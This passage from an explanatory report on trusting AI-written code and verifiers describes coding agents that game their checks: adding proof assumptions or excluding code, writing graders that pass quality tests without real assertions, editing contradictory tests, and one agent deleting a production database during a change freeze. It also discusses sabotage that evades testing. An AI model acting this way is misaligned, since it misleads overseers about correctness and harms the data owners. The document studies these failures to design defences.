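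A human reviewer noticed this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's standing instructions. The agent stopped but began to exclude whole pieces of code from proof, which had much the same effect. An automatic ban on such exclusions was impractical because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to be excluded. The project therefore relies on written instructions and human review to enforce the rule.

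The prover was sound throughout. Each assumption or exclusion enlarged the trusted base, but a report that counts only proved obligations doesn't show this. Philipp concludes that an agent will weaken what has to be proved if that is easier than strengthening the code.

The closest case to a runtime-generated verifier comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of open language models. Training the models required many programming tasks with automatic graders. For each task, an agent built both the grader and the environment in which the code would run. The team accepted a grader only if it failed the original code and passed the known solution.

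Requiring a grader to distinguish two versions of the code is a sensible test of a verifier, similar to breaking a program on purpose. But the agent had both versions, and in early runs it often wrote graders that told them apart without testing what the program did. The team added automatic checks for common shortcuts, and the agents found forms of these shortcuts that the checks didn't recognise. The team then had another model read each grader and its execution record to confirm that the result came from real assertions. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them good enough for training. The paper doesn't report how many trivial graders got through.

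This finding matters for any plan to trust an agent's verifier because it passes a quality test. If the agent knows the quality test, it can tailor the verifier to that test, just as it can tailor a program to visible tests.

*OS-Helix* (2026) describes another arrangement, for training agents that operate desktop computers, in which separate agents write the task and the grader. One agent proposes a task and its success conditions. The system then freezes both and passes them to a second agent, which writes the grader, so the first agent can no longer adjust the conditions to suit the grader. The grader must give no credit to the starting state, but a grader that rejected everything would also meet this requirement.

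Gaming seems to be much less common in ordinary work than in the impossible tasks. The K2 Team had GPT-5.6 Sol review 500 passing runs of its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and it flagged 24 of them (4.8 per cent). Most of those runs had found the answer in a place such as a setup file or a public repository, and only two had manipulated the grader. The count is approximate because it relies on a single model's review. The average on contradictory tasks was 38 per cent, and the difference suggests that gaming depends a great deal on whether the agent can find an honest way to pass.

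### A builder that did not overfit its tests

Sion and April looked for a gap between visible and withheld tests and found none. In their experiment with three small services, all 15 final programs passed both sets. In a pilot with 20 short functions, one program passed the visible tests and failed the withheld ones, but those withheld tests required something that the specification didn't settle.

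Sion and April's builder also received invalid tests, caused by the defect in the program that ran them. They allowed it to reject complaints that contradicted the specification, and the invalid tests made none of its programs incorrect. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed contradictory tests about half the time, either by editing the tests or by writing code to satisfy them. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Sion and April used a newer model, and their builder could dispute a test without failing the task, much like the agents that could call for a human.

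The result doesn't contradict *SpecBench*, where the smallest tasks also had the smallest gaps. Sion and April suggest that the strong builder and precise specifications may have suppressed the problem. An agent that can meet the specification directly gains nothing from a shortcut. An agent that writes a script from a one-line instruction has no precise specification, and it may also lack access to data it needs, as in the payments system case.

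### Error, pressure and sabotage

The same faulty program can pass the check for three reasons. The first is honest error, where the generator makes a mistake and the verifier happens to miss it. The second is optimisation pressure, where the generator or the search around it keeps changing the program or the check until they agree. The third is deliberate sabotage, where the generator aims for a particular harmful result and hides it, perhaps because an attacker has poisoned its training data or planted instructions in its context.

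Changing the check affects honest errors, optimisation pressure and sabotage differently. An honest error stays the same, so a new check has another chance of catching it. Optimisation pressure leads the generator to exploit whatever gap the new check leaves, but it produces correct code whenever that is the easiest way to pass. A saboteur avoids correct code even when it is easy. Thompson's compiler would have passed almost any ordinary test, because it behaved normally except when it compiled its targets.

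| Remedy | Honest error | Optimisation pressure | Deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester in a fresh context, or a different model | Catches more faults | Weakens with each retry against the same tester | Catches only what its tests trigger |
| Withheld tests | Catch the faults they cover | Work well until their results reach the generator | Miss a fault with a rare trigger |
| Clear instructions and a way to stop | Help if the generator notices a doubt | Large effect on some models | No reliable effect |
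| Proof kernel with a fixed specification | Rules out violations of the specification | The same, if the agent can't add assumptions or exclude code | The same, but not harm that the specification omits |
| Mediator with a fixed rule | Blocks actions that break the rule | The same, if there is no way round it | The same, but permits the worst allowed action |

None of the experiments in this section tested for sabotage. Their violation rates come from agents trying to finish a task, so they don't measure how often a hostile generator would succeed. Finding that a model rarely games its tests is also only weak evidence against sabotage, since a saboteur would have good reason to behave well in tests.

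Feedback gradually exposes separate testers and withheld tests to the agent. If an agent receives each failure and tries again, it eventually selects for errors the tester misses as well as for correct code. This may partly explain why the separate testers in Hamdi and colleagues' study approved wrong programs after rounds of revision, mostly on the hardest tasks. Sion and April slow this process by keeping the test code from the builder and returning only a failing example and the guarantee it violates, though each example still reveals something about the tests. A final set of tests that the agent can't retry against would give a less biased estimate of correctness, but someone has to write a new set once the agent has received the results.

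Proof and mediation hold up better against repeated attempts. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification, so a thousand attempts are no more dangerous than one. In the customer-records case, the mediator enforcing the company's own rule would refuse to delete Customer C however many times the agent retried its deletion program, as long as the agent couldn't edit the rule or reach the database by another route.

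## What a trustworthy chain of checks requires

An agent could still bypass a proof or a mediator by swapping the program after the check or forging the check's result. A company that lets an agent delete customer records has to prevent this itself, and most of that work comes before the agent starts.

| Link in the chain | Failure it stops | May AI produce it? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner fixes the requirement and the permitted effects | Program and check share a misreading | AI may draft, but the owner approves | Before the task |
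| The chain ends in a component older than the task | A verifier vouches for itself | Yes, if something else has already checked it | Before the task |
| The verifier's author works without seeing the code | The check copies the program's fault | Yes, in a separate session | Seconds for a simple check, otherwise minutes or longer |
| A proof, or a test on known programs, backs the verifier | A weak verifier accepts too much | AI may write proofs and suggest faults, but the owner settles the right answers | Often seconds, once the specification or test cases exist |
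| A clean environment reruns the checks | The generator edits a test or forges a result | Yes, but not during the task | Seconds to minutes |
| A launcher compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of files | The code that runs differs from the code that passed | Yes, but not during the task | Usually under a second |
| Timeouts and errors count as rejection | A missing answer passes for approval | Yes, but not during the task | Immediate |
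| A list names everything that nothing else checks | People rely on a guarantee nobody gave | AI may draft, but a person reads it | Mostly before the task |

### A contract before any code

Sion and April propose that the owner approve a document they call a Verification Contract. It states what someone must demonstrate before release, unlike a specification, which states what the system must do. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees (claims that a test could prove false) and the evidence each one needs.

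The sample contract covers a service that stores documents. One guarantee is that no request by user A returns a document owned by user B, whether A opens it directly, lists documents, searches, pages through results or exports. As part of the evidence, the tests must catch every deliberately broken version of the authorisation checks. The contract also records as an open question whether an administrator may read every document.

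The company's contract for the deletion task might contain these entries.

| Part of the contract | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | No deleted customer logged in during the past 90 days |
| Guarantee 2 | No deleted customer has a standing order |
| Guarantee 3 | Every customer who meets both conditions is on the list |
| Permitted effects | Remove customer records, and change nothing else |
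| Evidence | The checker rejects 60 faulty lists and accepts 60 correct ones |
| Open question | Does a customer who has only received a refund count as active? |

The third guarantee rules out a program that deletes nobody. Sion and April's format has no entry for permitted effects, but a mediator needs one to determine which effects to allow.

An agent may draft the contract, as long as a person approves it before any implementation exists. The draft may still leave out important questions. In Sion and April's experiment, the specification for the document service deliberately left five points open. The same-model verifiers that started from the specification alone raised two of these in most runs, and the verifier from another provider never raised either. No verifier asked about administrators, the open question in the sample contract. Sion and April gave their verifiers the specification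 rather than a contract, so the evidence for this part of their proposal is indirect.

Five principles govern how the builder, the verifier and the person responsible work together:

1. No self-certification. Nothing the builder produces, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own.
2. Information asymmetry. The builder never receives the checks, only failures that it can reproduce.
3. Specification before code. The verifier freezes its first set of checks before it sees the program.
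4. Verify, do not repair. The verifier demonstrates a defect and leaves the fix to the builder, because a verifier that repairs code acquires a builder's incentives.
5. Explicit residual uncertainty. The final report states what nobody verified for each requirement, and a person decides whether to release.

The first principle rules out the checker that the agent wrote alongside its deletion program. The third principle prevents a new checker from copying the program, but Guarantee 2 is needed to save Customer C's record.

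### Where the chain ends

A check on a verifier can be wrong too, and so can a check on that check. Aviation has long-standing rules for deciding where to stop checking. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, as one way to show compliance in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from A, the most critical, down to E, which has no objectives.

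Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C. Level B, for example, adds a requirement for independence when developers show that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The standard takes the system's requirements as given, so developers can comply by correctly implementing bad requirements. The first link of the aviation chain therefore also lies outside the software process.

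A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial guide by a user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a team must qualify a tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it neither introduces errors nor hides them. A compiler usually needs no qualification, because tests of the finished program cover its output. A tool that generates the most critical code, which nobody then reviews, must meet 76 objectives. Most tools can only miss an error, and they must meet 14 objectives, none of which concerns how the developers built the tool.

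By the same reasoning, a company could use an unqualified coding agent as long as something else verified its programs. The verifier would then need qualification, because nothing verifies its verdicts. This is only an analogy, since qualification under the standard applies to a particular tool for a particular aircraft system. But it suggests that the generated verifier is what must be shown to be reliable, even though it usually gets less attention than the generated program.

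The level of scrutiny also depends on how people use the verdict. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), a verification tool used at the two most critical software levels must meet stricter requirements if a team relies on its result to justify dropping other checks. An agent's proof therefore deserves closer examination when it replaces testing than when it supplements testing. When a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the team must also prevent a single error from affecting both tools and keep the unqualified tool from interfering with the qualified one. Pothon mentions shared software libraries as one of the risks.

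A tool that helps to qualify another tool may need qualification itself, so it helps if the last tool in the chain is small. A model checker searches a system's possible states for violations and can produce proof certificates. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, investigated whether a team could qualify a checker of those certificates instead of the model checker. It is less clear whether using two separately developed tools can replace qualifying one. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, notes that certification authorities may disagree about this because standards such as DO-178C give no guidance.

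For the customer records, the chain could end in a proof kernel or in the mediator that holds the database password. AI may have written either one, but each must have been in place, with its own evidence, before the agent received the task.

### Testing a verifier on seeded faults

The agent can now write a checker in a new session that contains the contract and the layout of the database, but not the deletion program. If it can prove the checker sound against the contract, a kernel can confirm the proof. Otherwise the company has to test the checker on lists of proposed deletions with known answers. Some lists are correct, and others contain a seeded fault, such as a customer who logged in 89 days ago or one who has a standing order. The correct lists are necessary because, without them, a checker that rejects everything would pass the test.

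Suppose the checker rejects all 60 faulty lists. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)^60. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. The company can therefore rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. After n faults without a miss, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

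| Seeded faults, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7 per cent. The bound also assumes that each fault is a separate random draw from the faults that matter, so sixty versions of the same date error provide little more evidence than one.

The bound fails if the seeded faults are unlike the generator's own. With the fault rate of 5.9 per cent from the invented case and no false rejections, a 5 per cent miss rate leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of a fault after a pass, well within the company's 1 per cent limit. But suppose that a third of the generator's faults come from misreading "active", and that the checker misses all of these and 5 per cent of the rest. It then misses about 37 per cent overall, and the chance of a fault after a pass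 is 2.2 per cent. If nobody seeded any faults of this kind, the test on 60 lists would not reveal the problem. Sion and April acknowledge that their 46 seeded faults may not represent the faults that agents make.

A better test would include the builder's own faults. Ghanem proposes combining them with independently seeded faults and matching programs without faults. Comparing the miss rates on the two kinds of fault gives the coincident-failure ratio. Collecting the builder's faults takes work, though, because at a fault rate of 5.9 per cent a company would need about 1,000 programs with known answers to find 60 faulty ones. Sion and April's builder made no errors in 15 runs, so those runs would have supplied no faults for the test.

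The agent must not see the test set or keep submitting new checkers until one passes. A checker with a 5 per cent miss rate has a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60 faults. If the agent can submit ten such checkers, the chance that at least one passes is 38 per cent. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and replacing them from time to time.

The evidence also applies only to the checker that was tested. If the agent writes another for the next task, the count starts again at zero. Testing 60 different checkers on one fault each would measure only their average miss rate, and an average of 5 per cent could mean that one checker in twenty catches nothing. Aviation treats changes to tools similarly. Pothon says a tool's qualification can be reused only if, among other conditions, its version, operational requirements and environment have not changed, and the FAA expects an impact analysis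 and new verification after a change to a verification tool.

The company could keep one checker and change only its settings, such as the number of days, from task to task. It could also run the whole test set on every new checker. If checking each list takes a tenth of a second, 60 faulty and 60 correct lists take 12 seconds. Preparing the lists takes longer, but the company only has to do that once for each kind of task, apart from replacing lists that agents may have learned.

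### Rerunning the checks in a clean place

A tested checker is still useless if the agent can edit it afterwards or report a result that never occurred. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when measuring how well agents write checkers. Its 300 tasks come from known security flaws in open-source software. For each task, an agent has to write a static analyser rule that reports the flaw in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the repaired version.

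The agent works for up to 50 minutes in an isolated workspace, where it can compile and try out its checker. The system then freezes the source code. A separate verifier, which the agent can't see, rebuilds the checker from that source in a clean workspace and runs it on both versions. A compiled file or altered setting in the agent's workspace therefore can't affect the result. Refusals, missing checkers and errors in the checker's code all count as failures.

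On average across 21 combinations of model and agent software, 78.3 per cent of attempts produced a checker that could be rebuilt, and 73.7 per cent produced one that also distinguished the two versions. Only 32.3 per cent passed the full evaluation, which also tests for false alarms elsewhere in the code and for checkers that recognise one particular patch. A language model judges parts of this evaluation.

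The evaluation also scores how the agent worked and whether it finished normally, so some of that drop is unrelated to the finished checker. When He et al. removed those two criteria for one combination, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with OpenCode, the pass rate rose from 39.7 to only 48.7 per cent, although 90.7 per cent of its attempts had distinguished the two versions. Telling one faulty program from one correct program is therefore a weak test of a checker, as the first row of the seeded-fault table suggests. The K2 Team initially accepted its generated graders on much the same basis.

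Time was also a limit, as only 7.2 per cent of attempts had produced a passing checker after ten minutes. These checkers have to analyse large programs, so a checker for a list of customers should take much less time to write. But a company can't assume that an agent will write a good verifier for a complex property while a user waits.

For the deletion task, a fixed script copies the program and the checker to an account that the agent can't write to and runs both there. Suppose the payments database times out when the checker looks up Customer C. A carelessly written checker could treat the empty reply as "no standing order" and accept the deletion. If the checker's rules count a timeout as a rejection, C's record is not deleted.

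The script should record whether a check failed or could not run. After the defect in their test-running program, Sion and April concluded that such software should reject a test it can't execute instead of reporting a failure. The program being checked should not run in either case, but it needs correcting only if the check failed. If the check could not run, the check needs correcting.

### Connecting the check to what runs

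The agent might edit the program after the check, perhaps only to tidy a log message, and the program that runs would then contain a change nobody had checked. To prevent this, the clean environment records a cryptographic hash of the program it checked, and the launcher refuses any program with a different hash. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file of any size. Almost any change to the file gives a different value, and finding another file with the same value is infeasible in practice.

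Compiled programs need another step, because the checker may examine source code while the machine runs something a compiler made from it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a trusted builder that computes the hash H of the source code and of the build settings, compiles the program and measures the result. It then signs a statement about these three values:

(H(source), H(settings), measurement of the program)

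The statement certifies that this source, built with these settings, produced this program. People still have to trust the builder, so *Attestable Audit* requires it either to be open source and reproducible or to have publicly available binaries.

*Kettle* (2026) applies a similar method to the build, from a list of declared inputs to the finished file. The build runs in a protected area of the processor, so the machine's operator can't read its memory or inject code. If someone swaps the output afterwards, the new file's hash won't match the signed record. A user can check the record locally by comparing hashes and verifying one signature from the processor's hardware, but has to trust the processor's manufacturer for that signature.

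The deletion program is a script, so the launcher would record the hashes of the script, its libraries and its interpreter, along with those of the checker and the contract. It should also record the hash of the deletion list the checker approved. The launcher should pass that list to the mediator instead of running the program again, because a second run could produce a different list if the data had changed. If Customer B logs in after the check, the hash will still match, but the mediator's own lookup covers that case.

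### What the owner still has to trust

The chain leaves some things unchecked. For the customer records, these include the company's definition of activity, the accuracy of the payments data, the mediator's code, the launcher, and the assumption that the seeded faults resemble real ones. If the checker has a proof, the kernel and the translation of the contract into logic are also unchecked.

Sion and April propose an assurance report that gives each requirement one of four statuses: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report also lists the supporting evidence and its limits. In their sample report, one limit is that nobody has tested what happens when two copies of the payment service receive the same retry at once. They leave out an overall trust score because no research shows how to combine a proof, a set of tests and a fault count into one number.

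The list should change with experience. If a customer complains that the company deleted a record despite a regular card payment, the owner should add card payments to the contract as a guarantee or an open question. The old evidence doesn't cover a new guarantee, so the checker needs another test with new faulty lists.

### Costs and false rejections

The largest requirement is probably the owner's time, because someone who knows the business has to write the guarantees and decide the right answers for the test lists. Computing is a smaller but recurring requirement. In Sion and April's experiment, a separate verifier that worked from the specification alone used about 67,000 tokens per run, in addition to what the builder used.

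False rejections can cost more than either. Even with the test-running program repaired, the two-stage verifier's tests blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. That fell to 2 when Sion and April removed the tests that misstated the specification. But they used a correct reference program to do this, and a company with a new task wouldn't have one.

A longer chain also gives a correct program more chances to be rejected. If five checks each independently reject 3 per cent of correct programs, together they reject 14 per cent. In the invented case of 100,000 programs, the verifier stopped 1,855 faulty ones. If it also rejected a tenth of the 94,100 correct ones, it would block about five correct programs for every faulty one it stopped. The company would probably accept that for permanent deletions, but not for a script that formats a report.

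People also stop paying attention when a gate requires them to approve too many actions. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, a person who audits a sample of limited, reversible actions will catch more errors than one who approves every action. Studies of automation support this prediction, but nobody has tested it on coding agents. Where a person approves actions, Ghanem recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and that someone occasionally add deliberate faults to their queue.

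### Matching the chain to the stakes

Ghanem proposes deciding how much autonomy to allow based on five properties of an action: how serious an error would be, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the decision must come, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important, and a person always controls changes to the specification. The proposal has no experiment behind it, and each organisation sets its own thresholds.

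For the customer records, the company could match the chain to the action like this.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a list of inactive customers for staff to read | Small | Yes, by discarding the list | The agent's own tests, with a warning that nothing else has checked the list |
| Email the customers a farewell offer | Small | No | A contract, a checker written without the code, a clean rerun and matching hashes |
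| Move the records to an archive that can restore them | Serious if nobody notices | Yes, for a limited time | The same, plus the seeded-fault test, a mediator and an audit of a sample |
| Delete the records permanently | Serious | No | The whole chain, with a proof where possible, and a person who approves the list |

Moving from the last row to the third may take less work than any improvement to the checker. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a declared freeze on changes. A snapshot made recovery possible, and the vendor responded by automatically separating development data from production data and improving its rollback. An archive would protect Customer C in the same way, as long as it kept records long enough for someone to notice the mistake. C pays every month, so if the archive kept records for 60 days, at least one payment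 would arrive from the supposedly inactive customer in that time, and the company could make that payment restore the record automatically.
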